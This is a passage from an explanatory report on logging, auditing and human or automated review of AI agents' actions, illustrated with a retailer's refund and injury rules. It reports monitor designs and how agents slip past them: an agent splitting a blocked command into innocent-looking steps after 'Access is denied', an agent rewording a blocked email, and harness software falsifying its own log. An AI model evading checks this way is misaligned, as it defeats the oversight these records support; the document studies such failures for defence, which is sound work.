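The retailer should log the refunds that the gate allows as well as those it blocks, because any refund issued in breach of Rule A will be among the allowed ones. The log also helps when the gate itself has a fault. If an engineer discovers in June that the gate has ignored store credit since March, only the log of allowed refunds can show which orders were affected. For the same reason, the retailer should record every "no injury" verdict under Rule B, so that someone can go back and look for injuries that the reviewing model missed.

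Zhao describes what an auditor can conclude from such logs. The auditor and the operator first agree on the rule and its version, the actions and period covered, the records to use and who writes them, and how to judge the claim from those records. The retailer might claim that the refunds desk approved every refund in March that brought the total refunded on an order above $500. One such refund without an approval contradicts the claim if the log of approvals is complete. Supporting the claim is much harder because the auditor needs evidence that the log captured every refund. An auditor who can neither contradict nor support the claim from the records reports this and names what is missing.

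The case number links entries from otherwise unconnected systems. Without it, an investigator would have to match the refund, the alert and the approval by time and amount, which fails when a customer returns two identical heaters on the same day. The case number also preserves the order of attempts. In an example from Nian and colleagues, a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent changes the text and tries again, and a person approves the second version. An auditor who sees only the sent email cannot tell whether the agent complied with the policy or found a way around it.

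Code outside the model should generate the number, because an agent might copy the wrong one. Under Rule B, the same number should appear in the customer's message, the officer's notes and the instruction to stop selling the kettle.

### What an audit needs from the record

*Auditable Agents*, which Nian and colleagues published in April 2026, offers a way to judge whether such a record is good enough. It names five dimensions, all of which an audit needs:

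- Action recoverability: the record shows what happened in enough detail to reconstruct it. A log that notes a database query but omits its contents covers the action without making it recoverable.
- Lifecycle coverage: it includes retries, approvals and handovers as well as the final action.
- Policy checkability: someone can decide from the record whether the action complied with a stated rule.
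- Responsibility attribution: it links the action to the user, agent, tool and approver behind it.
- Evidence integrity: something protects the record against later change. The paper grades this protection from none, through append-only storage and hash chains, to digital signatures.

The paper divides auditing tools into "detect" (before deployment), "enforce" (during execution) and "recover" (afterwards). Its measurements favour enforcement. When 1,000 consecutive calls passed through Aegis, a gate that also signs and chains its records, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls were delayed by 23.1 milliseconds or less. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks the researchers selected and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls.

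Recovery was much less accurate when there was little evidence. Nian and colleagues hid statistical signals in text written by several cooperating agents, then removed all the agents' names. Using the signals, they correctly attributed between 21% and 25% of the output, compared with at most about 4% using other methods. A retailer could hardly discipline anyone or repay a customer based on either result. The researchers also built all the tools they tested and have not yet fully audited a deployed system, so the framework is better supported as a checklist than as a proven method.

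### How a hash chain reveals a change

A hash function turns any text into a number of fixed length, its hash. In a hash chain, each hash depends on the new record and on the hash before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), record(i))

Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, whose results are too long to work out by hand. To show the principle, we can use a toy function that multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the refund in dollars, divides by 997 and keeps the remainder. The chain starts from 1, and the log holds refunds of $120, $740 and $60.

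| Record | Original hash | If someone changes $740 to $470 | If nobody records the $740 refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| $120 | 127 | 127 | 127 |
| $740 | 632 | 362 | – |
| $60 | 496 | 600 | 949 |

If an employee changes the second record but leaves the hashes alone, a program that recalculates the chain gets 362 where the log has 632, and reports the break. If the employee also replaces 632 with 362, the break moves to the third record, where the program gets 600 and the log has 496. The toy function makes cheating easy, since a refund of $1,737 also gives 632, but nobody knows a practical way to find such a match for SHA-256.

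An employee who can rewrite the whole log can replace every hash from the altered record onwards and make the chain consistent again. Someone else therefore has to keep a copy of the latest hash, 496, where that employee can't change it. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that gives operators the newest hash to keep in separate storage that prevents changes. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) adds that if an operator runs an append-only log within its own systems, outsiders still have to trust the operator.

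The larger weakness, shown in the last column, is that the hashes don't reveal an event that was never recorded. If nobody records the $740 refund, the chain runs from 127 to 949 and every hash is correct. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a hash-chained log for agents, therefore excludes completeness from its goals. Its log guarantees the integrity of recorded events, but not that every event reaches the recorder.

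A hash chain protects a false log entry just as well as a true one. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent's software keep a hash chain over its own log and falsify entries as it wrote them. In 14 runs the software omitted the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

### Finding events that nobody recorded

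Sequence numbers help reveal missing entries if the system assigns them early enough. The log in *aiAuthZ* numbers its entries, and its verification program reports any gap. But if a logger assigns each number as it writes the entry, an entry it never writes leaves no gap. The retailer's payment code should take a number as soon as the agent proposes a refund, store the proposal, and only then release any money. If it cannot store the entry, it should hold the refund. These steps matter most on busy days, so *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* treats whether the log stays complete under load as a separate question from whether anyone can alter it.

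The agent should not have permission to write to the log's storage. Shah and Kathrotia assume that an attacker can control what an agent reads, and thereby what it does, so they keep the audit log in a store that the agent cannot modify. This also protects the log from an agent that deletes files while tidying up. It does not help if an attacker steers the agent to a route that has no logging, a problem that Shah and Kathrotia list as unsolved.

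To find refunds missing from its own log, the retailer needs a record kept by another party, such as the payment provider's ledger. A refund payment in the ledger with no matching log entry points to a missing record or a route around the gate. A logged refund with no matching payment points to a failed refund or a false entry. The comparison is worth running routinely because it tests the whole refund path.

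Dai and colleagues tested this approach on coding agents. They kept a separate ledger of what passed between each model and the software that ran it, and set their rules for comparing the two accounts before they had any of the test records. The comparison detected 64 of 66 deliberate alterations and flagged none of 84 clean records. Careful reading was less reliable when tested on a different set of 115 altered records. One model detected 49% of the alterations, and another detected 85% but also flagged 42% of the unaltered originals. Panels of three people, deciding by majority vote, detected 37%.

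The separate ledger also exposed a fault that nobody had planted. In 19 of 28 runs, SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, saved a record that lacked some of the model's tool calls. When a model sent several calls at once, the software rejected them and logged neither the calls nor the rejection, so the saved record still looked complete. An operator should not expect its framework to provide an independent record. Dai and colleagues had a language model inspect the code of 16 agent frameworks, and it found none whose records an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

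The second source also has to show who took each action. In another of Zhao's examples, a mail gateway shows four emails from an agent's account and the agent's log shows three. A person may have used the same account, so the auditor cannot tell whether the agent sent the fourth. The retailer can avoid this problem by giving its agent separate credentials with the payment provider.

The retailer has no ledger that lists injuries, so for Rule B it can instead compare the number of messages its chat platform received with the number of verdicts from the reviewing model. A match shows that the model checked every message, but not whether its verdicts were correct.

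### Recording what reached the model

Suppose a customer tells an AI agent in the morning that her kettle scalded her. As the conversation gets longer, the software summarizes the early messages to save space, and the summary leaves out the scald. In the afternoon, the agent offers her a voucher. A log of the agent's actions would show the voucher but not why the agent offered it.

Shah and Kathrotia propose recording such steps, which they call state transfers. The software around a model (its harness) moves information between the prompt, the conversation history, long-term memory and the outside world. They identify eight kinds of transfer: reading something in, assembling the prompt, condensing it, writing to memory, merging memories, acting, rolling back to an earlier state, and delegating to another agent. A transfer can admit text that nobody checked, lose information when text is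 rewritten, or restore only part of an earlier state. In one test that Shah and Kathrotia cite, programs that condense prompts kept on average only 17% of the constraints that users had set.

For each transfer, the harness records the source and hash of each input and output, the checks it ran and any approval in force. For a summary, it also lists which of the user's constraints survived. In 240 test runs, half of them with a planted fault, these records caught 98.3% of the faults with no false alarms. A log of tool calls alone caught 16.7%. In 98.3% of the faulty runs, the full records led to the exact step where the fault began. That fell to 48.3% when the researchers removed the fields that link each piece of text to its origin. The researchers designed both the records and the test, and have not tried the method on live systems, so an operator should expect weaker results.

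The records take little storage or time to write. They averaged 524 bytes, and writing one took a median of 12.5 to 22.1 microseconds, or 81.6 for a summary. With 20 transfers in each conversation, the retailer would store about 210 more megabytes a day, plus the stored text. The records add little for Rule A, because its gate gets its facts from the payment system. Under Rule B, they would show whether the injury report was still in the agent's context when it offered the voucher.

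### The model's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and an operator can store whatever part of it the developer supplies. This reasoning can suggest a motive that the other fields don't show. If an agent proposes two $300 refunds on one order, the gate holds the second one regardless of the explanation. The reviewer would then check the list of items if the reasoning mentions two broken lamps, but would have grounds to check every other split refund that week if it mentions staying under $500.

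The model's written reasoning is still its own account, and the stated reason may not have caused the action. A model may omit an influence, such as an instruction hidden in a product review, or give an acceptable reason for something it would have done anyway. Shah and Kathrotia have the harness write every record because the model may misreport what it read or why it acted. Reasoning that reveals a plan to avoid the limit deserves investigation, but innocent-sounding reasoning is not enough to show that the agent complied.

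Readers tend to give an agent's words too much weight. Dai and colleagues asked three models to identify which passages in agents' records rested on something other than the agent's own statements. The models overstated the share of such passages by 18 to 55 percentage points. The retailer's review screen should label the reasoning as the agent's statement and show the stored facts beside it.

A better way to test a suspected cause is to run the case again without it. Engineers can load the same conversation, prompt and model version into a copy of the system that cannot issue payments, remove the suspicious product review, and see whether the agent still proposes the refund. They need several runs with the review and several without, because a model's output varies between runs. They can do this only if the inputs were stored and the developer still offers that version of the model.

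### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires logging for high-risk systems. These include systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as sorting job applicants or scoring people's credit, and AI in certain regulated products under Annex I, such as medical devices. The retailer's service agent probably falls outside both groups, but a system used by a bank or an employer may be covered.

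Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires that high-risk systems "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime (quoted from the unofficial copy at artificialintelligenceact.eu). The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification: when each use began and ended, the reference database, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

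Under the Act as adopted in 2024, providers (Article 19) and deployers (Article 26(6)) must keep the automatically generated logs under their control. Providers develop a system or market it under their own name, and deployers use one. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. Operators should confirm that period in the amended text; Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes.

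The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed all three duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. A system already on the market before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The Commission may also reduce some duties, including those in Articles 12 and 19, for Annex I products where sector-specific law gives equivalent protection. The Omnibus has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

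Logs that meet Article 12 may not answer an auditor's particular question. Zhao objects that the article does not specify which records would settle a given claim, or who should write them. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and errors are insufficient where people and AI share the work, because many failures arise in delegation and oversight. Standards may eventually add detail. In September 2026, the international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, was a final draft, and its European counterpart was awaiting approval.

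### How long to keep the logs

A log detailed enough for a reviewer to answer every question about the agent also contains a lot of information about customers. Under the Omnibus, EU data protection law continues to apply to personal data handled under the AI Act, so the six-month minimum doesn't allow an operator to keep everything. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that detailed records conflict with data minimisation, the principle of collecting and keeping no more personal data than a purpose requires, but they don't resolve the conflict.

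The retailer can largely decide access and retention field by field. The entries for Rule A contain amounts, times and reference numbers, which it could keep as long as its other accounting records. An injury report contains health information, so only the product-safety team should be able to open it, and the retailer may need it for as long as the customer could bring a claim. Ordinary conversations are harder to decide on because deleting them after a week protects customers but also destroys the only evidence of injuries that the reviewing model missed. Keeping all of them for a month and a small random sample for longer would be a reasonable compromise. The reviewer's free-text reason needs a limit too, since people write things there about customers that no rule requires.

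Removing a record from a hash chain breaks the chain, so the system in *aiAuthZ* stores the encrypted content separately and calculates each hash from the decision and a fingerprint of the content. After the retention period, it erases the content and adds an entry recording the deletion, and the chain still passes verification. The retailer could then prove that it had held a refund in March without keeping the conversation.

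An ordinary hash can still reveal short, predictable data. Anyone who obtains the hash of a phone number can hash every possible number until one matches. Shah and Kathrotia suggest keyed hashes for identifiers. Nobody can test guesses against a keyed hash without the secret key. The retailer should store that key apart from the log and destroy it when the retailer no longer needs to match the identifiers.

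## Choosing which cases go to a person

Every verdict goes into the record, but only some should be sent to a person for review. The retailer has to decide how likely and how serious a problem must be before a reviewer gets the case.

### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose a customer who has paid $2,000 for furniture asks the agent to send it to a different address. Most customers who ask for this have moved house or made a mistake, but occasionally a thief has taken over the account. An employee can phone the number on file, which takes six minutes and costs $5 in wages. The call exposes four in five thieves and misses the rest because they have also changed the phone number.

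Let p be the chance that the request is fraudulent, L the loss if nobody intervenes, e the chance that a review prevents the loss, and c the cost of the review. Without a review, the retailer expects to lose p × L. With one, it pays c and still expects to lose p × L × (1 − e), because some thieves pass the check. The review is cheaper if

c + p × L × (1 − e) < p × L

which simplifies to

p × L × e > c

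The retailer should therefore phone whenever p is above c ÷ (L × e). In this example, the threshold is 5 ÷ (2,000 × 0.8), or about 0.31%. At that threshold, the retailer makes 320 calls for each attempted theft. Those calls cost $1,600 and save $1,600 on average.

This threshold is much lower than most people would guess. A request with a 5% chance of fraud is probably legitimate, but a $5 phone call to check it saves $80 on average. Many systems flag a case only if a model's score reaches 0.5, and *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) uses that setting in all its tests. A retailer that used the same setting would not flag the 5% request.

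The formula requires a probability, and a model's score may not be one. The retailer would have to follow up several thousand requests that score 0.003 to find out whether three in a thousand are fraudulent. The burden of a review also varies. It includes the annoyance of innocent customers whose orders wait, and it rises when reviewers are busy, because each new case delays the ones behind it. The value of e may fall then too, since people who approve requests all day tend to stop reading them. The formula also treats each case separately, so it gives too little weight to a fifth report about the same kettle model, which may reveal a defect in thousands of other kettles.

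This way of setting the threshold fails most seriously for harms that nobody can price. If the retailer valued a customer's death at $10 million, the threshold would be one in 1.6 million. No check can estimate a chance that small, and almost any conversation about an appliance might exceed it. The threshold also depends on a guess at L, and the person who bears the loss never agreed to that figure. For such harms, the retailer should first decide what share of true cases must reach a person and how quickly, then pay for enough reviewers to do this. Rule B takes this approach and sets a deadline instead of a price.

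### Why most alerts about rare events are false

Suppose 20 of the retailer's 20,000 daily conversations report an injury. The reviewing model catches 95% of them (its recall). It also wrongly flags a small share (its false-positive rate) of the other 19,980. The table compares two false-positive rates.

| | 1% false positives | 0.2% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Injury reports flagged | 19 | 19 |
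| Other conversations flagged | 200 | 40 |
| Alerts a day | 219 | 59 |
| Share of alerts that are true (precision) | 8.7% | 32% |
| Injury reports missed | 1 | 1 |

When harmless conversations outnumber injury reports by 999 to 1, a check that catches 95% of the reports and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless conversations is wrong in more than nine in ten of its alerts. Catching every report would add only one true alert a day, while cutting the false positive rate to 0.2% would remove 160 false ones.

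A check with low precision can still be useful. At 8.7%, the safety officer finds one injury in every 11 or 12 alerts, compared with one in every 1,000 conversations picked at random. But false alarms take up time, and they add up across many rules. If 23 rules each wrongly flagged 1% of harmless actions, and their errors were independent, together they would interrupt about 21% of those actions.

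Beno measured this effect with 23 rules for coding agents, such as a rule against permanently deleting data. He tested mainly decision models, which return a probability for each question instead of writing text. When each rule was a single sentence, the eight best models caught 85–90% of hazards and wrongly flagged 1.2–2.7% of cases per rule. Together the rules interrupted 12–32% of harmless actions.

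He then added examples and counterexamples to each rule. One model's recall rose from 89.3% to 98.2%, while the share of harmless actions it interrupted fell from 30.6% to 4.8%. On scenarios written later, it interrupted 4 of 60 harmless actions, down from 15. Three strong models did about as well when ordinary paragraphs set out the same boundaries, so the extra information probably helped them more than the format did. Results on real traffic may be worse, because language models wrote and labelled all the test cases and Beno's company, Agent Approve, is developing a product of this kind.

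The retailer can easily try the same thing. It should give the reviewing model its decisions about what counts under Rule B, with examples such as the neighbour's burn and the injured dog, instead of just the one-line rule. It should also give the model the whole conversation. When Beno cut very long actions short, 19 of 21 models lost between 9 and 39 percentage points of recall, though he had only 20 such actions to test.

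Checking flagged cases a second time can also reduce false alarms, but it may clear some cases that were rightly flagged. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that decides whether Claude Code may take an action. A fast first stage gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. A second stage then reasons about the actions the first one flagged. On 10,000 real actions, the second stage cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. But on 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped its instructions, the share that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true value of that 17% could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

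A developer may accept that tradeoff, because a wrongly blocked agent usually finds another way to do the job. With the same miss rates, the retailer would lose more than three injury reports a day instead of one or two. For Rule B, the second stage should rank the alerts by urgency and discard none.

### How many reviewers the alerts need

At six minutes each, 219 alerts make about 22 hours of work, which would keep one officer on duty around the clock busy 91% of the time. Alerts arrive irregularly, and an officer that busy has little chance to catch up after several arrive together.

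An average of 9.12 alerts arrive per hour, and one officer can finish 10 per hour. By queueing theory, the mean time from alert to decision is therefore 1 ÷ (10 − 9.12) hours, or about 68 minutes. About 41% of cases take more than an hour, calculated as e^−(10 − 9.12), where e is here the mathematical constant 2.718.

| | One officer, 219 alerts | Two officers, 219 alerts | One officer, 59 alerts |
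|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time each officer is busy | 91% | 46% | 25% |
| Mean time to decision | 68 minutes | 7.6 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Cases that take over an hour | 41% | about 0.01% | about 0.05% |

Rule B's clock stops when the officer opens the case, which is six minutes earlier on average, but with one officer 38% of alerts would still miss the deadline. The fallback, which sends an alert to the second officer after 30 minutes without a response, was meant for emergencies but would apply to 59% of alerts.

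Reducing false positives to 0.2% helps about as much as putting a second officer on duty day and night, which would take more than four extra full-time employees.

These figures come from the standard queueing models M/M/1 and M/M/2, which assume that:

- alerts arrive independently, at the same average rate day and night;
- handling times vary randomly around six minutes, with many short cases and a few long ones (an exponential distribution);
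- officers take alerts in order of arrival, do no other work and take no breaks;
- these conditions last long enough for the queue to settle.

If every case took exactly six minutes, one officer's mean time to decision would fall from 68 minutes to about 37. Uneven demand would lengthen it. If half the day's alerts came in six evening hours, about 18 would arrive each hour, and one officer would end the evening with around 50 unopened. Because the officer is already so busy, even 11 more alerts a day, a rise of 5%, would increase the mean time to decision from 68 minutes to 144.

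### Severity tiers

An officer who handles alerts in the order they arrive may spend ten minutes on a report of a healed blister while another customer's kettle is still spraying boiling water. The retailer can avoid this by sorting alerts into tiers, each with its own recipient and deadline.

| Tier | Example | Recipient | Deadline | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The danger continues, or someone needs medical help | Product-safety officer, by telephone | 10 minutes | Call the second officer, then the head of product safety |
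| 2 | A scald the customer has already treated | Product-safety officer on duty | One hour | Second officer after 30 minutes |
| 3 | A $640 refund on hold | Refunds desk | Four working hours | The desk's supervisor |
| 4 | A kettle that gets too hot but has hurt nobody | Product-quality team | Next working day | Weekly list to the head of product safety |

A customer in an emergency can't wait ten minutes, so the agent should immediately tell her to call an ambulance and, if she can do so safely, switch off the power.

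The tier should depend on how bad the harm would be if the alert were true. If there is a one-in-twenty chance that a kettle is still spraying, the alert belongs in tier 1, even though most such calls will be unnecessary. Reversibility and reach help in judging severity. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes grading agents' actions on a scale from 0 to 10. An easily undone change confined to the user's workspace scores 0, damage such as deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and irreversible harm to a whole company scores 10. A separate scale measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action, because an agent that deletes a database on request is a different problem from one that does so unasked.

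Taking urgent cases first helps even without more staff. Suppose one officer receives the 219 alerts and a tenth of them are in tier 1. If the officer always opens tier 1 alerts first, those alerts wait about six minutes on average, while the others wait 68 minutes instead of 62. The benefit disappears if the check puts everything in tier 1, and a serious case wrongly put in a lower tier can be left waiting. If a customer has not said whether the danger continues, the alert should go into tier 1 until someone finds out.

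### Patterns across several actions

The five complaints about one hot kettle would each fall into tier 4, but together they may justify taking the kettle off sale. The retailer therefore needs an alert that counts complaints by product.

A count needs a threshold, which should depend on each product's usual rate of complaints. Suppose the retailer sells 400 appliances, and each normally attracts one complaint about overheating every two weeks. By chance alone, about six products a week will receive three or more complaints. Across all 400, a product will receive five or more in a week only about once every 15 weeks, so the retailer might set the threshold at five. That would be too high for an appliance that normally attracts one complaint a year, for which two in a week would be about as unlikely as five are for the others.

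Repeated refusals are another useful sign that a case needs human review. Anthropic's auto mode stops Claude and asks the user after the classifier refuses three actions in a row or 20 in a session. If each harmless action had an independent 0.4% chance of refusal, three refusals in a row would almost never happen by accident. When they do happen, a person should look, because the agent is probably persisting with something it should not do or the classifier keeps misjudging that kind of task.

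### OpenAI's Auto-review

An operator can also reduce the number of cases by defining routine actions that need no approval. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, normally runs in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can read files, edit those in permitted folders and run local commands, but cannot use the network. It needs approval for anything else. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second agent that decides on these requests in place of the user.

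In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, Codex carried out 9,280 within the sandbox without review. Auto-review examined the other 720, approving 713 and refusing 7. After four of the refusals, Codex continued in a safer way, and after the other three, it stopped and asked the user. With manual approval, the user would have received 720 requests.

The snapshot shows how rarely Auto-review interrupts people, but not how often it is right, because it doesn't show how many of the 720 actions were harmful. Trębacz and colleagues measured recall on synthetic cases because real traffic contains too few dangerous ones. Auto-review refused 90.3% of the cases in which an agent overreached by transferring data unintentionally, weakening security or doing something irreversible. It refused 99.3% of selected attacks that used planted instructions. That figure fell to 90.2% when the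 researchers included attacks that deleted or altered data, though they considered most of the additional misses minor.

According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the reviewing agent receives the user's messages, Codex's visible updates, relevant tool calls and their results, and the exact request, but not Codex's hidden reasoning. Anthropic's classifier receives less, because the company removes the agent's own messages and all tool results. This prevents Claude from persuading the classifier to approve an action and keeps hostile text in a web page away from the classifier. However, the classifier may lack the context to identify where a job number or file name came from.

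OpenAI ends a Codex turn after three consecutive refusals, or after ten among the last 50 reviews. The second limit catches an agent that mixes refused requests with harmless ones, since any approval resets the count of consecutive refusals. The documentation advises users who get too many routine requests to adjust the boundary with narrow exceptions. Broad exceptions defeat the purpose of the boundary, yet Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's users had allowed every command beginning with "python", which can run almost anything.

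Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled Auto-review into approving commands it should have refused, and they do not expect a system of this kind to offer guarantees. Auto-review never examines actions inside the sandbox. A model deliberately hiding its intentions could do harm there or write a request that looked innocent, so the researchers recommend separate monitoring for that risk.

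### OpenAI's monitor of its own coding agents

OpenAI has such a monitor for its internal coding agents. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) reports that the model GPT-5.4 Thinking reads each session after it ends, including the agent's reasoning and the results of its tool calls. Within 30 minutes it assigns a category and a severity level and alerts staff to suspicious cases. Less than 0.1% of traffic is not monitored, mainly from custom or local setups, but with tens of millions of sessions, that could still be tens of thousands.

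In five months, no real session triggered the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 sessions triggered moderate alerts, and the company's safety oversight and security response teams reviewed them. That is about seven a day, few enough for people to read properly. Many came from staff deliberately testing the system, so the total doesn't measure how often agents misbehaved in ordinary work.

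Reading whole sessions lets the monitor find patterns that a review of single actions could miss. In one session, an agent received an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around it, including splitting a suspicious command into small steps that each looked harmless. The agent eventually complied with the restriction. OpenAI found that its own instructions had encouraged this behaviour and rewrote them, which made similar incidents less common but did not end them.

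The 30 minutes begin only when the session ends, so an agent in a long session could do damage hours before anyone gets an alert. Under Rule B, the same delay would use up half the hour even if the conversation ended immediately. This arrangement predates the paging protocol that OpenAI adopted after July 2026.

According to IT Brief UK, the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, as well as others. This is encouraging, but it measures recall only on incidents that people noticed. Suppose agents misbehave 100 times, and employees report the ten most obvious cases. If the monitor flagged all ten but only 30 of the other 90, it would catch everything the employees reported, but its recall would be only 40%. The share of reported incidents that the monitor flags would be a fair estimate of its overall recall only if employees noticed a representative sample,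 but incidents that are obvious to a person are likely to be easy for a model to detect too. OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet confidently measure how much the monitor misses in real traffic.

The retailer faces the same problem with customers who phone to complain about injuries. Reading a random sample of unflagged conversations avoids the bias, but if staff read only 200 and find no injury reports, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%, or almost 300 missed reports a day. They would learn more by concentrating the same effort on conversations that scored just below the threshold, where misses are more likely.

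### Replacing most human approvals with a model

The threshold formula is one argument for letting a reviewing model replace most human approvals. The fastest model in Beno's tests cost $0.46 per thousand requests, so each request cost about a ten-thousandth of the $5 for a phone call. At that price, an operator can afford to review actions that people would not have time to examine.

People also review poorly when they have a lot to review. Anthropic reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers used Claude Code, and a clearly dangerous command replaced one ordinary permission request in each session. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. It allowed 6 that testers had refused.

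Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result. The testers knew they were not working on their own projects, and people might be more careful with their own data. A clearly dangerous command is also an easy case for a classifier. Even so, people would have to be more than six times as vigilant in real work to match the classifier. Anthropic has since made the classifier the default, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) notes that interactive terminal sessions now start in auto mode on every plan.

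Evidence from actual use supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. People who choose auto mode may use Claude for different tasks, which could explain part of the gap. *RADAR at Meta* (2026), a blog post about Meta's automatic review of code changes, has a similar problem. It reports that automatically reviewed changes had a production incident rate one-fiftieth that of changes reviewed by people. If the system approves mainly low-risk changes, as its design suggests, its incident rate would be lower even if its judgement were no better than people's.

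The first argument against replacing human reviewers with a model is that the model may not know what a command will do. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shall We Approve?* that the same command to clean and rebuild a project may delete temporary files in one folder and source code in another, depending on a file that the command calls. They built 102 tasks with harm hidden in this way and paired each with a harmless task that used the same request and command. Without an approval step, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 62.7% under Claude Code's auto mode. Wu and colleagues ran auto mode's classifier on an OpenAI model, so Anthropic's own version might do better.

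One proposed method runs each command in a copy of the workspace with the network switched off. A reviewing model then receives a report of what changed, and the system either keeps the result or restores the earlier state. This reduced harmful outcomes to 7.8% and blocked only 1.0% of the harmless twins of harmful cases. Without the report, the same model blocked 61.8% of the twins. The result supports giving better evidence to any reviewer, human or model, because a person who read only the command could not have told the twins apart either. The method is limited because restoring a folder cannot undo an email or a payment.

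Models have more difficulty when permission is unclear. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li et al., 2026) tested auto mode on requests where the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was not. According to BestHub's summary, *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the miss rate was 81.0% and the false-positive rate was 19.8% across 253 actions. The researchers chose difficult cases and tested an earlier version, so the figures do not describe normal use. But Anthropic also found that, in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had recognised the danger and then wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A request to "clean up the PR", for example, does not authorise an agent to overwrite a shared project's history.

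A model's mistakes can also repeat on a larger scale than one tired employee's. If an attacker finds wording that gets past a widely used classifier, the same wording may work on every system that uses that classifier. Wu and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to the defence, and the attackers who misled Auto-review were OpenAI's own testers and models.

The evidence is strong enough to justify having a model take over routine approvals from a person who has already made many that day, but it doesn't show that a model does better than a person who has the time and information to consider a serious decision. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its usage figures also suggest that people pay more attention to larger questions, since users reject 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval.

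The retailer could therefore let a reviewing model decide on refunds between $500 and $1,000, provided the head of finance first changes Rule A. Staff should then read a random sample of the refunds the model approved, since reading only its refusals would miss any it approved by mistake. Injury reports should still go to the safety officer.

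## Giving the reviewer the means and the authority to decide

When the gate held the $740 refund for a vacuum cleaner, employee 212 at the refunds desk spent just over four minutes on the case and approved it. How much this review protected the retailer depends on what the employee could see and what they could have done other than approve the refund.

### What the screen should show

The simplest screen the retailer could build would look like this:

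```
issue_refund(order=71552, amount=740.00)
Approve?   [Yes]   [No]
```

The employee can confirm from it only that 740 is more than 500, which the gate has already established. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) concludes that people who get a prompt without context are essentially guessing. It adds that most approval prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line, while richer displays, such as a comparison of a file before and after a change, appear with other kinds of approval.

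*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that user review played a part in 105 of the 290 reports it analysed. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files (some reports fall into both groups).

A better screen for the same refund would look like this:

```
HELD REFUND   case C-81447               answer due 14:02

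Proposed      Refund $740.00 to the card that paid for order 71552
Rule          A, version 3: above $500.00 on one order, a person
              must approve
Earlier       Refunds on this order: $0.00

For           Courier reported damage on delivery
              Customer's photo of the casing  [open]
Against       No serial number visible in the photo
              Customer still has the vacuum cleaner
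Not known     Whether the customer would accept a replacement

If you approve the refund, the money leaves within seconds, and the retailer can recover it only by asking the customer to repay it. If you refuse, the agent gives the customer your reason and offers a free return. If you don't answer, the refund stays on hold and your supervisor gets the case at 14:02.

Agent's statement (unchecked)   [show]

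[Approve $740.00, once]  [Refuse]  [Ask customer]  [Send to supervisor]
Reason (required): ______________________
```

The retailer should decide in advance which facts appear under "For" and "Against", and take them from its own systems. If the agent chose them, the employee would see the case as the agent saw it. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites experiments in which judges, law students and members of the public gave more weight to risk after seeing an algorithm's risk score.

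The line about recovering the money shows the employee how careful to be. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on agents' requests, suggests that permission prompts should show whether an action is recoverable. An employee who isn't sure can use the "Ask customer" button instead of guessing or passing the case on.

The agent's statement stays hidden at first because, in studies Green reports, explanations did not help people make better use of an algorithm's predictions and sometimes made them trust wrong ones. Asking people for a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion has worked better. The retailer could therefore have the employee record whether the photo shows damage before the "show" button works. This slows the review, so it suits a $3,000 refund better than a $510 one.

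### Who may decide what

An employee who can only approve or refuse individual refunds can do little about an agent that proposes a bad one every five minutes. The retailer needs a written list of who can make which decisions, including the larger ones.

| Decision | Who may take it alone | Who may reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse one refund | Any employee at the refunds desk | The desk's supervisor |
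| Pause one agent's refunds | The desk's supervisor, or the engineer on call | Head of finance |
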